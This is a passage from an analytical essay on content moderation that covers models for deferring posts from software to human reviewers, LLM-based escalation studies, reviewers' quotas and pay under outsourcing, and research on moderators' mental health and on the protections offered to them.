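Putting the likeliest violations first makes sense if software leaves up every post below the removal threshold. A review can then help only by leading to a removal, so its value rises with p until the threshold, instead of peaking at p = 0.5 as in the derivation above. The second paper's scoring counts a harmless post as zero, so clearing one adds nothing to the total. Lykouris and Weng's own model, however, penalizes removing a harmless post.

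New posts can keep overtaking an old one in a ranked queue, so some posts may never be reviewed, whereas a first-come, first-served queue eventually reaches every post. If reviewers get through 1,000 posts a day and 1,200 higher-ranked posts arrive every day, nobody will ever read the ones below. Waiting further reduces a post's chance of review, because its predicted future views fall as it ages. Meta's system can reserve a share of reviewers' time for each queue, which protects small queues but doesn't help the lowest-ranked posts within a queue.

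If a post never ranks high enough for a person to review it, the default outcome stands. The Scottish councillor's video stayed up this way through two reports and two appeals.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Lykouris and Weng ask what software should do when reviewers are scarce and posts continue to do harm while they wait for review. In their model, each post has a level of harm, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is harmless. The software doesn't have access to this level, so its provisional decision is based on the average for the post's type, meaning features such as its format or wording. A reviewer who reaches the post learns its true level of harm and reverses the provisional decision if it was wrong. The software then adds the result to its data on that type. The model divides time into short periods, and some types, such as videos, may take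 longer to review than others.

People view a post for a limited number of periods, its lifetime ℓ, and a wrong decision does damage in each one. Let r be the expected loss per period under the software's better guess. (If every post's harm is either +1 or −1, r is min(p, 1 − p) again.) The expected total loss is r × ℓ for a post that nobody reviews, but only r × d for one that a reviewer reaches after d periods. However, every post in the queue delays the posts behind it.

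Sending every post to reviewers works almost as badly as sending none. Suppose one post arrives each period, reviewers finish one every two periods on average, and people stop viewing a post after 100 periods. By the hundredth period, about 50 posts are waiting, so a new post will wait about 100 periods. From then on, reviewers reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it.

Fixed thresholds avoid this, but Lykouris and Weng find two faults in them. First, a threshold on a type's average cost can miss the posts most in need of review. If nine in ten posts of a type have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which looks safe, yet one post in ten does serious harm that only a reviewer can find. Review would help much less with a borderline type whose posts all have a cost near zero. Second, fixed thresholds ignore the backlog, even though the numbers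 of posts and reviewers change during the day.

Their remedy is to send a post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side is what the platform stands to lose by skipping the review, and the right side stands for the delay that one more post would cause. The constant β converts one into the other. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(K × ℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax the longest lifetime.

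With four types and a lifetime of 100 periods, β is 0.05. If costs are +1 or −1, the rule becomes 5 × min(p, 1 − p) ≥ Q. When no posts of a type are waiting, the rule admits any post of that type. With one waiting, it admits scores between 0.2 and 0.8, with two it admits 0.4 to 0.6, and with three it admits nothing. These happen to be the same bands as in the table of reviewer errors, because delay, like error, adds to the cost of deferral. When a reviewer becomes free, software assigns them the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and reviewing speed.

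Lykouris and Weng judge a rule by its regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised planner who has the same number of reviewers but suffers no delays. The planner may shift reviewing time around within a window of w periods. For their rule, regret grows no faster than

w√(K × ℓmax) + K

whereas for software alone, or reviewers alone, it can grow in proportion to ℓmax. If posts stay in circulation 100 times as long, the main term of the bound rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. No rule of a broad class can do much better, because in some settings every such rule has a regret of at least √ℓmax/6. In a simulation where the number of reviewers kept swinging between nine and two, the new rule's regret stayed close to zero, and rules that ignored the backlog did much worse.

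### Types of post that nobody reviews

The discussion so far has assumed that the software already has an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice, that estimate has to come from reviewers' decisions, and reviewers see only the posts the software sends them. A common approach, called optimism, is to give another review the highest value consistent with the data. That value tends to be high for types with few reviews, so the software tends to send those posts to a reviewer.

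Lykouris and Weng show that using optimistic estimates to choose posts for review can fail completely. In their example, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have much shorter lifetimes. Because of this, even the most optimistic estimate gives less benefit to reviewing a video than a text post. The text queue is always longer, so each available reviewer gets another text post. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos at all. With no reviews to show that videos were harmful, the software left every one of them up.

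This failure is hard to notice from inside the system because reviewers are busy, their decisions are correct, and the software's record on the posts they see keeps improving. Lykouris and Weng say that one of the papers on Meta's system uses a similar optimistic rule. They also say that their own model is stylised and leaves out much of what Meta does, so the example shows a risk but doesn't establish that Meta's queue has failed this way.

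The fix is to add a second queue that holds a single post. The software fills it with a post of a type that it can't yet confidently call harmful or harmless on average, and the next reviewer takes that post first, even if others matter more at the time. Regret after T periods is then roughly on the order of √(K × ℓmax) + K × ℓmax/√T. The second term is the added regret from learning, and it halves each time the running time quadruples. Another version learns from features that types share and pools types that take similar time to review, so its guarantee does not worsen as the number of types grows.

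A platform could instead have staff label a separate random sample, as platforms already do to estimate prevalence. Lykouris and Weng object that this takes up reviewing time that the main queue may need more. They are right about the time, but a random sample has the advantage of including types of post that the software does not distinguish.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to large language models, which can answer questions or judge posts. The model gives an answer and a confidence level, such as how many of its repeated attempts agree. The system defers if the model's accuracy at that level is below 1 − M/c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer and M is the total penalty for a review. M includes the delay a review causes to later questions, so the threshold changes with the backlog. If an error has a penalty of 1,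 and a review has a penalty of 0.1 and delays no other questions, the system defers whenever accuracy is below 90%.

This system also learns only from the questions it defers, so it starts by assuming that the model is less accurate than the data suggest. With an ordinary average, a few lucky answers might make the model look accurate, and the system would then stop deferring to experts and never get the answers that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, where they reasonably assume that the expert always gives the correct answer.

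### When reviewers don't see the true answer

Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers make no errors, and they list imperfect reviewers as an open problem. This assumption matters more than their other simplifications because reviewers' decisions both settle the posts they see and train the software to settle the rest. A reviewer's error can therefore affect posts that no reviewer sees.

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, describe a system in which the same fallible people judge the deferred cases and supply the training labels. Suppose posts concern two groups, A and B. Eighty per cent of reviewers are always right about A but right only half the time about B, and the other 20% are the reverse. If software assigns posts to reviewers at random, they are right about 90% of posts on A and 60% of posts on B. Keswani and colleagues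 prove that this gap does not shrink as the system trains on its own answers, because it favours reviewers who agree with its current predictions and has no independent answers to check them against.

One proposal is to start with some knowledge of which reviewers suit which posts, for example by matching a reviewer's background to the subject. This works if everyone agrees what a right answer is and some people are better placed to see it, as with slang or a local political reference. It helps less with a post attacking migrants, because part of the dispute is whether migrants, the post's author or neither should count as the better judge.

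For such posts, it is even unclear what counts as reviewer error. Suppose careful reviewers who all know the rule would split 60 to 40 on a post. If the majority is right by definition, a reviewer picked at random errs 40% of the time, and by the table above, deferral isn't worthwhile. Taken literally, the cost model implies that platforms should let software decide the posts that divide people most.

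This strange result comes from treating each reviewer as a noisy instrument for measuring a fact. A reviewer can also notice that the rule fits the post badly and escalate the case to someone with the authority to decide how to interpret it. The models here leave out escalation because in them every review is final.

### Missing evidence and missing policy

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, route posts according to the reason for doubt. They ask a language model whether a post falls under a rule and allow it four answers: yes, no, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition. Evidence is inconclusive if, for example, a video's transcript is missing or a frame is unclear. The definition is inconclusive if the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself. In their design, posts with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while inconclusive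 definitions lead the platform to update the rules or retrain the model.

The distinction fits the disputes between Meta and the Oversight Board. Judging the German post about "gang rape specialists" required deciding whether a sentence without a quantifier refers to all migrants, and more evidence wasn't needed. Bullying cases more often lack evidence, such as what two teenagers said to each other last week, and a senior reviewer helps only if they can find out more than the first reviewer did.

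A second, much simpler program then estimates the chance that the language model's answer is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, the confidence the model reported and the two "inconclusive" flags. If the estimate falls below a threshold τ, the post goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues choose τ to minimise this cost:

C(τ) = c_mis × FP + (c_rev − c_mis) × TN + c_rev × FN

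Here c_mis is the cost of a mistake that gets through and c_rev is the cost of a review. FP is the number of wrong answers the system accepted, TN is the number of wrong answers it escalated, and FN is the number of right answers it escalated unnecessarily. The cost of a review is based on the reviewer's time and wage, and the cost of a mistake on the business lost when customers leave. In the experiments, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake.

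Under the simple derivation at the start, that penalty would rule out review, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time and so has an expected penalty of at most 0.5. The formula still allows review because it counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice. A caught mistake avoids the penalty c_mis, and the middle term then subtracts c_mis again. This affects the choice of threshold in the same way as doubling the penalty for a missed mistake.

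The tests used 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, on subjects such as military conflict and drugs. The nine language models were small or older by the standards of late 2026. On the texts, the method did best with GPT-4o mini, escalating 148 of about 900 test items at a reported cost of $38. Using the best simple measure of uncertainty led to 331 escalations and a cost of $132, while trusting every answer cost $127.

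A rough recount without the double credit changes part of this result. Trusting every answer cost $127, and the test set contained 150 wrong answers, which implies a cost of about 85 cents per mistake and 54 cents per review. The 148 reviews therefore cost $80. The formula implies that the system caught about 100 mistakes and missed about 50, and the missed ones add about $42. The total is a little over $120, only slightly less than the $127 for no review. The simple measure costs nearly $220.

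The method is good at finding mistakes. About two in three of its escalations caught a real one, compared with one in three for the simple measure. Whether this saves money depends on what a mistake costs. Counting only lost customers leaves out harm to the people a post attacks, who may not be the company's customers.

The results on videos were weaker. Costs fell for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o but not for the Qwen and Llama models. With one Gemini model, escalations fell from 90 to 20 and the reported cost dropped, but the system got worse overall at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident without making that confidence more reliable, so Bachar and colleagues left it out.

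Leaving out the two "inconclusive" flags raised costs, most clearly for two Gemini models. But the models abstained on fewer than 5% of items. The experiments measured errors and costs, but not whether a model chose the right flag or whether the senior reviewers and policy team could then settle the post. Sending posts to different people depending on the kind of doubt is sensible but largely untested.

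### Escalating when model agents disagree

A single model can be confident about a post that divides people. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to detect such posts by giving five copies of one language model different instructions. Each copy stresses one concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each writes a justification and votes to keep or remove the post.

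Software then checks whether at least four of the five agents vote the same way, which counts as agreement, and whether their reasons are similar. To compare reasons, it turns each justification into a list of numbers and averages the similarity of the ten pairs. An average of at least 0.72 counts as similar. The two results combine into four possible states. The test covered 1,000 comments from a public collection of hate-speech ratings that keeps each person's rating separate, so human disagreement could be scored from 0 to 1.

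| State | Reasons | Votes | Suggested meaning | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | agree | safe to automate | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | different | agree | stable conclusion | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | split | conflict of values | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | different | split | missing context or noise | 635 | 0.73 |

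Wawer and Chudziak want to send people the comments that produce convergent disagreement, where the agents notice the same features of a comment but disagree about what to do. This suggests that the agents weigh those features differently. In the test, people also disagreed most about these comments.

Wawer and Chudziak's signal had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, compared with 0.38 for similarity of reasons alone, 0.34 for the split of votes and 0.26 for a single agent's stated confidence. They also used the signal to pick out the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement. It scored 0.59 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Similarity alone scored 0.51, and flagging every comment would score 0.40. The ranking held when they repeated the test with two other models. The advantage disappeared when the five instructions were identical, so it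 comes from the different perspectives and not just from asking five times.

The improvement is real but modest, and one row of the table counts against the theory. People disagreed considerably more about comments where the agents voted the same way for similar reasons than about those where the agents voted the same way for different reasons. The first group was supposed to be the safest to automate, but it had only 41 comments, so the figure is uncertain. The agents also split on 762 of the 1,000 comments. Escalating every split would overwhelm the reviewers, while escalating only the 127 would catch at most about half of the most disputed quarter of comments.

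Wawer and Chudziak examine one of the 127 comments closely. It complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The agents for harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those for free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human raters were sharply divided, with a score of 0.82. The disagreement could come from a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech. It could also come from missing context, since nobody can tell who "these people" are, and a reader who knew might find the comment easy to judge. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish the two explanations, and that the written justifications may not reflect how the model reached its vote.

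Bachar and colleagues try to draw that distinction by allowing two "inconclusive" answers, so the methods could complement each other. A platform might use the split among agents to find a disputed post, then ask whether more context would settle it. Running five agents on every post would be expensive, but a platform could reserve them for posts already in doubt.

Wawer and Chudziak's advice conflicts with the cost model, under which a post that divides people is a poor use of a reviewer. Both can be right, depending on who receives the post. Sending it to whichever ordinary reviewer is free mostly replaces the software's guess with that person's opinion. Sending it to someone with the authority to interpret the rule can settle that post and later ones like it, so the time spent on the review is spread over all of them.

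## Setting quotas and protecting reviewers

On a real platform, reviewers' speed and error rates depend on how long they have for each post and on what happens to those who take longer, though a model of deferral can take both rates as given. Large platforms mostly set these time limits and consequences through contracts with outsourcing firms.

### How platforms buy review

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) cites press estimates that the moderation industry was worth $8 billion in 2024 and that companies pay up to $500 million a year to a single contractor. Contractors include TaskUs, Telus and Teleperformance, which also sell many other kinds of office work. The platform supplies the rules, and the contractor hires, trains and pays the people who apply them.

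Reviewers' pay varies widely. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 reviewers recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and nearly four in five earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. Of the 19 reviewers it studied around Seattle, 11 earned at least $90,000. The news site Zeale reported that workers at Sama, a contractor that reviewed posts for Meta in Nairobi, described earning about $1.50 an hour. Meta told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support.

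Outsourcing also lets a platform change how much review it buys without dismissing its own staff. Telus laid off 2,062 people when its contract with Meta in Barcelona ended (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). A former reviewer in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch that her employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, leaving her without a stable income (*How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, 2026). Reviewers with so little job security have good reason to avoid being the slowest on their team.

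IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that outsourcing shields technology companies from liability, because the responsible employer is a vendor in a country with lax enforcement. The complaint is serious, but avoiding liability can't be the only motive. Facebook could hardly have doubled its reviewers within months in 2018 by direct hiring alone, and it needed speakers of many languages.

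### What a quota leaves for each decision

Contractors usually judge a reviewer by speed and accuracy. They measure speed as handling time, the average time spent on one item, or as the number of items reviewed per day. They measure accuracy with a quality score, the share of the reviewer's decisions that match an auditor's.

A handling time and a daily count are the same target in different units. A reviewer who must finish 400 items in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, or 63 seconds if the shift includes an hour of breaks.

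Platforms rarely publish their quotas, so most known figures come from workers. University of Queensland (2025) describes interviews with reviewers in India who routinely received about 1,500 items per shift. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported 700 to 1,000 cases in a report by the labour rights group Equidem, summarised in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. A TikTok reviewer in Colombia told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) that his target was 900 videos a day. Former YouTube reviewers, some of whom had sued the company, reported 100 to 300 items a day, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*.

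| Reviewers | Target | Average time per item in an eight-hour shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube contractors | 100–300 items a day | 96–288 seconds | Gizmodo |
| Sama, Nairobi | 50 seconds per item | 50 seconds | Zeale |
| Colombia and Kenya | 700–1,000 cases a shift | 29–41 seconds | Altiorem |
| TikTok, Colombia | 900 videos a day | 32 seconds | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
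| India | 1,500 items a shift | 19 seconds | University of Queensland |

In some of these accounts, the daily counts and the times per case don't quite match. Equidem's workers said they had 7 to 12 seconds per case, but 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take three hours and 20 minutes, less than half a shift. The TikTok reviewer had about 15 seconds per video, so 900 videos would fill less than four of his seven working hours. Loading posts and recording decisions may take up the rest, or the shortest times may apply only to some queues. The daily counts are probably more reliable, since workers see them every day.

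The averages also cover very different work. A reviewer can dismiss an obvious advert for fake sunglasses in two seconds and spend the time saved on something harder. But nineteen seconds is not enough to watch a one-minute video, and a reviewer who takes five minutes over one hard post uses the time allotted for about 16 items.

Reviewers who miss targets can lose a large share of their pay. In Colombia, TikTok reviewers who reviewed too few videos or came back late from a break could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. Equidem's report describes bonuses of up to 70% of total pay, and one worker in Ghana said his made up 72% of his income.

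The former YouTube reviewers also said they were allowed an error rate of 2% to 5%. For someone reviewing 300 items a day, that means 6 to 15 mistakes, as judged by the auditor.

### What the targets reward

Chatterjee, a University of Queensland researcher who interviewed reviewers in India, said they commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. This would be expected when a target is based on the number of decisions. Removing a post may require picking a rule and a reason from a menu while leaving it up takes one click, or the reverse may be true, so the screen layout can influence whether a doubtful post stays up.

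Speed targets also discourage escalation. Suppose a reviewer with a quota of 400 posts a day can't classify one of them. Guessing takes 20 seconds and has a 60% chance of matching an auditor's decision. Escalating takes 90 seconds because the reviewer has to explain the problem, and the extra 70 seconds is about the time allowed for a whole post. If auditors check 3% of decisions, a guess has only a 1.2% chance (0.4 × 0.03) of leading to a recorded error. A reviewer who guesses on ten such posts a day saves nearly 12 minutes and gets about one recorded error every eight days.

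A contractor can avoid discouraging escalation by leaving escalated posts out of reviewers' handling times or by counting a justified escalation as a correct decision. Otherwise, reviewers may escalate too few of the posts the policy team most needs to see.

The quality score rewards reviewers for predicting the auditor's answer. This is useful when the policy team has settled the question, as Meta's has for attacks on migrants that contain no quantifier. But when the rule is unsettled, a reviewer who notices the problem gains nothing by recording an honest reading that differs from the auditor's. If all reviewers guess the auditor's answer correctly, they get a perfect score that hides any disagreement about the rule.

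Some reviewers also have harder queues than others. Suppose reviewers match the auditor on 99% of easy posts and on half of the disputed ones. They can reach 95% overall only if disputed posts make up no more than about 8% of their work. But platforms deliberately send reviewers the doubtful posts, so a uniform accuracy target penalises the people who handle the hardest ones.

These effects are plausible, and the interviews support the first of them, but none of the workers' accounts measures how error rates change with speed. In the simple cost model of deferral, with reviewers who err on 10% of posts, deferral cost 0.2, half of it for the review itself. Halving the time per post might cut the review cost from 0.1 to 0.05, which would save money only if the error rate stayed below 15%. A platform could measure how speed affects its error rate by giving the same posts to comparable groups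 of reviewers with 20 seconds, 60 seconds or no time limit per post, then checking their answers against those of a slow and careful panel.

### Surveys and clinical interviews

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University, reports one of the first large surveys of reviewers' mental health. The team recruited reviewers through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It included the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about distress in the past week, scored out of 40. Of the 188 people who completed it, 35% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Nearly half scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. People who saw distressing posts every day scored higher than those who saw them less than once a month.

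Nobody knows how many reviewers saw the invitation and ignored it. People whose work had hurt them may have been more willing to answer, or too exhausted to. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't confirm that everyone who answered was a reviewer.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, dealt with much of this by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry, where about 80% of the roughly 200 reviewers took part. This time 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34% scored 13 or more. Depending on how the 40 or so reviewers who didn't answer would have scored, the share of all the company's reviewers in the moderate-to-severe range would be between about a fifth and about two-fifths.

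The lower rates may mean that self-selection had inflated the first survey. But the company's reviewers were also younger than the first group and mostly in Asia, and only 29% of them saw distressing material daily. For comparison, Spence and DeMarco cite one study in which 17% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and another in which adults in the general population averaged 4.7 points. The company's reviewers averaged 10.7.

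But they also found that half of the 89 reviewers who had moved over from customer support said moderation had improved their wellbeing. The company's wellbeing service, designed specifically for reviewers, might explain this, but answering angry customers all day is also hard. A study that compares reviewers with the general public can't separate the effect of disturbing posts from the effects of low-status office work.

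Gauthier and colleagues compared the 19 reviewers in the Seattle area with a closer comparison group, 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support and had similar pay, hours and education. Both groups filled in questionnaires and had structured clinical interviews. The researchers also gave the questionnaires to their 166 reviewers abroad.

| | Reviewers abroad (166) | US reviewers (19) | US comparison group (26) |
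|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | not assessed | 5% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | not assessed | 16% (3 people) | 0% |

The questionnaire flagged five of the 19 American reviewers for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but interviewers diagnosed it in one. A questionnaire can pick up sleeplessness, low mood and poor concentration that have other causes, whereas a clinician can ask about the cause. In the comparison group, nearly a third scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression, but interviewers found no current mood disorders. The true rate of PTSD among the reviewers abroad may therefore be well below 26%, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't interview those reviewers, whose pay and conditions were very different from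 the Americans'.

The comparison between the two American groups is weaker than it looks. Gauthier and colleagues report that reviewers were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three reviewers had one, against none in the comparison group. Their test gives a p-value of 0.04, while an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07. They also report a very large gap in the severity of PTSD symptoms, but interviewers rated these symptoms only in people who had experienced something that counts as a trauma. All 19 reviewers qualified, because repeated exposure to the material they review counts when it happens at work. Only one of the 26 people in the comparison group qualified, so the other 25 could hardly score above zero.

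More than half of the American reviewers had experienced major depression at some point, versus about a quarter of the comparison group. The job may have caused some of these episodes, or people with a history of depression may be more likely to take the job or stay in it. None of these studies measured reviewers' health before their first shift, so the results can't show whether the job caused any of the episodes.

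Experiments are better at showing cause, but they have measured effects only over minutes. In *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026), 202 online participants judged 32 images, most of them graphic, against rules based on Facebook's. Their average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. Over the next five minutes, while reading an unrelated article, they reported an average of nearly ten intrusive thoughts about the images. The study had no comparison group that viewed harmless pictures, but it is hard to think of another explanation for so sharp a rise. It is still unclear whether such reactions fade or accumulate over months of full-time work, and the best way to find out would be to follow new recruits from before their training.

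### What courts and settlements have established

Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American reviewers who said the work had damaged their mental health. It covered about 11,250 current and former reviewers, each of whom was due at least $1,000, or more with a diagnosis. The average was about $4,600 before legal fees. Facebook also agreed to give reviewers tools to mute videos and watch them in black and white. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the illnesses.

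Spence and DeMarco cite a 2024 Spanish court ruling that a reviewer's mental illness was due to the job. In a separate case, the union FIST asked a Barcelona court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs at Telus, alleging that Telus and Meta had retaliated against workers for exercising their rights. According to The Straits Times, more than half of the workers affected by the layoffs had already started legal action over pay that allegedly depended on their language and origin.

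The largest body of diagnoses comes from Kenya, where former Sama reviewers sued Sama and Meta after losing their jobs. In December 2024 the court received medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and diagnosed severe PTSD in 81% of them. Sama has called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate" and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it invests heavily in training and wellness programmes.

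Kanyanya's figure is far above the one case in 19 that interviewers found around Seattle. Much of the gap could be real, since the Kenyan reviewers earned a small fraction of American pay and had lost their jobs. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological injury are more likely than their colleagues to be injured, and both the claimants and the psychiatrist knew what the assessments were for. The diagnoses are evidence about those 144 people, but they can't establish how common PTSD was among everyone who did the job.

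In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in the country, although Sama had employed the reviewers. The ruling matters beyond Kenya because it weakens the protection that outsourcing might otherwise give a platform. In another claim, 30 former reviewers are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The wider dispute was continuing in mid-November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). In Ghana, lawyers said in April 2025 that they were preparing claims for people who had reviewed posts for Meta in Accra.

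### When repeated exposure changes a reviewer's beliefs

The work could also make reviewers worse at their jobs without making them ill. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before, whether it is true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Reviewers see the same conspiracy theories repeatedly, and some have told journalists that they came to doubt the Holocaust or stopped believing that the September 11 attacks were terrorism.

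*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reviewers at TaskUs, most of them in India and the Philippines. During a shift, 199 reviewers rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about Covid-19, half of them false. After filling in some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

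The reviewers rated 45.3% of the new headlines as true and 48.5% of the repeated ones, a relative increase of 7.1%. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so the reviewers became a little more credulous in general. Surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines gave effects of similar size, so training and experience as a reviewer apparently gave no protection.

In a second experiment with 239 other reviewers, one group again began by rating how interesting the headlines were, while the other began by rating how accurate they were. The first group later found repeated false headlines 0.09 points more believable than new ones on a six-point scale. This effect disappeared in the second group. The estimate of the benefit of the accuracy prompt is imprecise (0.15 points, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.28), but the two larger surveys gave nearly the same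 figure, which makes it more credible.

A general warning doesn't seem to work as well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pools many such experiments, in which telling people in advance that some claims might be false made no significant difference to the effect. People apparently have to judge each claim for themselves.

These are small effects from a single repetition within one sitting. Reviewers may see a popular falsehood hundreds of times, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect grows with repetition. But nobody in these experiments was moderating, and rating how interesting a headline is may be more passive than checking it against a rule. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs, though they had registered their analyses in advance.

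The rule being enforced probably determines whether ordinary reviewing protects people as the accuracy prompt does. A reviewer enforcing a rule against medical misinformation has to consider whether a claim is true. A reviewer deciding whether a post targets more than half of all migrants doesn't have to, and may read the same accusation all day without asking if it is accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking reviewers to judge accuracy even when the rule doesn't require it. This would add a few seconds each time, which is a lot for a reviewer who has only nineteen seconds per post.

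A related finding may matter more for value judgments. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged wrongdoing to be less unethical after repeatedly encountering descriptions of it. The participants were not reviewers, but if reviewers respond the same way, they would gradually become more tolerant of cruelty. A quality score might not reveal the change, because auditors look at the same material every day. And since platforms train classifiers on reviewers' decisions, the software could learn the same tolerance.

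### Which protections help

The best-known protection, and one of the cheapest, is letting reviewers blur images or turn them grey, as Meta does. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites several early tests in which blurring or filters reduced negative feelings while people worked as efficiently as before. But McDonough and colleagues report newer studies, by some members of their group, that tried both tools in a simulated moderation task. In those studies, with 674 participants in all, people who viewed blurred or grey images had as many bad effects as those who saw the originals, even when they could choose the format themselves.

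The studies measured somewhat different things, and participants who look at disturbing images for half an hour may not respond like people who do it for a year. Still, Facebook promised black-and-white viewing in a settlement before anyone had good evidence that it worked, and the later evidence is poor. These tools also don't help with written abuse, and a reviewer who needs to read a facial expression or a small caption has to turn them off.

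McDonough and colleagues tested advice that circulates among journalists to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. The half of participants who did so had about as many intrusive thoughts as the others, and their anxiety rose about as much. Their intrusive thoughts were somewhat less vivid and less unwanted, but not significantly less distressing. In another experiment, which both research groups describe, pictures of cute animals during breaks left experienced reviewers more stressed.

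Limits on exposure have better indirect support. In both of Spence's surveys, people who saw distressing material daily reported more distress than those who rarely saw it. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure, but most of their reviewers spent only a few hours a day on such material, perhaps because employers already capped it. If so, the study provides little evidence about what would happen without a cap.

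If a cap limits each reviewer to two hours of violent videos per eight-hour shift, a queue that occupied one reviewer all day needs four. The contractor doesn't need four times as many employees, because reviewers can spend the rest of the shift on milder posts. But it has to train four people in the rules on violence, and each of them gets a quarter of the practice. If the queue requires knowledge of a local conflict or an uncommon language, there may not be four suitable people.

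Rotating reviewers between types of content has the same drawback. Spence and DeMarco recommend it, along with compulsory breaks, based on evidence from other high-exposure jobs.

Telus says distressing material makes up less than 5% of what its staff review, according to the Oman Observer's *BIG TECH MODERATORS UNITE TO FIGHT TRAUMA*. A moderator who reviews 1,000 items a day could still see nearly 50 distressing ones. The figure is also an average, so a company that concentrates such material in special queues could report the same percentage while a few people see little else.

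Counselling is harder to evaluate because the people who use it may be those who need it most. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, about two-thirds of reviewers used the wellbeing service at least occasionally. Users had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than non-users but no less general distress. Most said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Reviewers who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. A TikTok reviewer in Colombia who had sought psychological help elsewhere told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company's support was "just for show".

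TaskUs goes further and gives reviewers regular resilience training during paid time. Savio and colleagues, all TaskUs employees, followed 311 participants for up to 18 months. Secondary traumatic stress stayed level, while burnout rose slightly and resilience and satisfaction with the work fell slightly. The researchers present these results as encouraging because earlier studies led them to expect people to get worse. But everyone received the training, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

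The first measurement also came late, when reviewers had been in the job for two months on average, and only 131 of the 311 had a third one. Those 131 had started with an average stress score of 20.2, while the average for the other 180 works out at 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical. They could address this concern by starting the programme at different sites in a random order, or by comparing two versions of it.

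Some of the most promising evidence concerns ordinary working conditions. In Spence's first survey, people were less distressed if they had supportive colleagues or heard how their work had helped users, and more distressed if they felt bad about taking breaks. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant. Distress can make colleagues seem less supportive, so the cause could run either way. But telling reviewers what their decisions achieved takes little effort and is worth testing properly.

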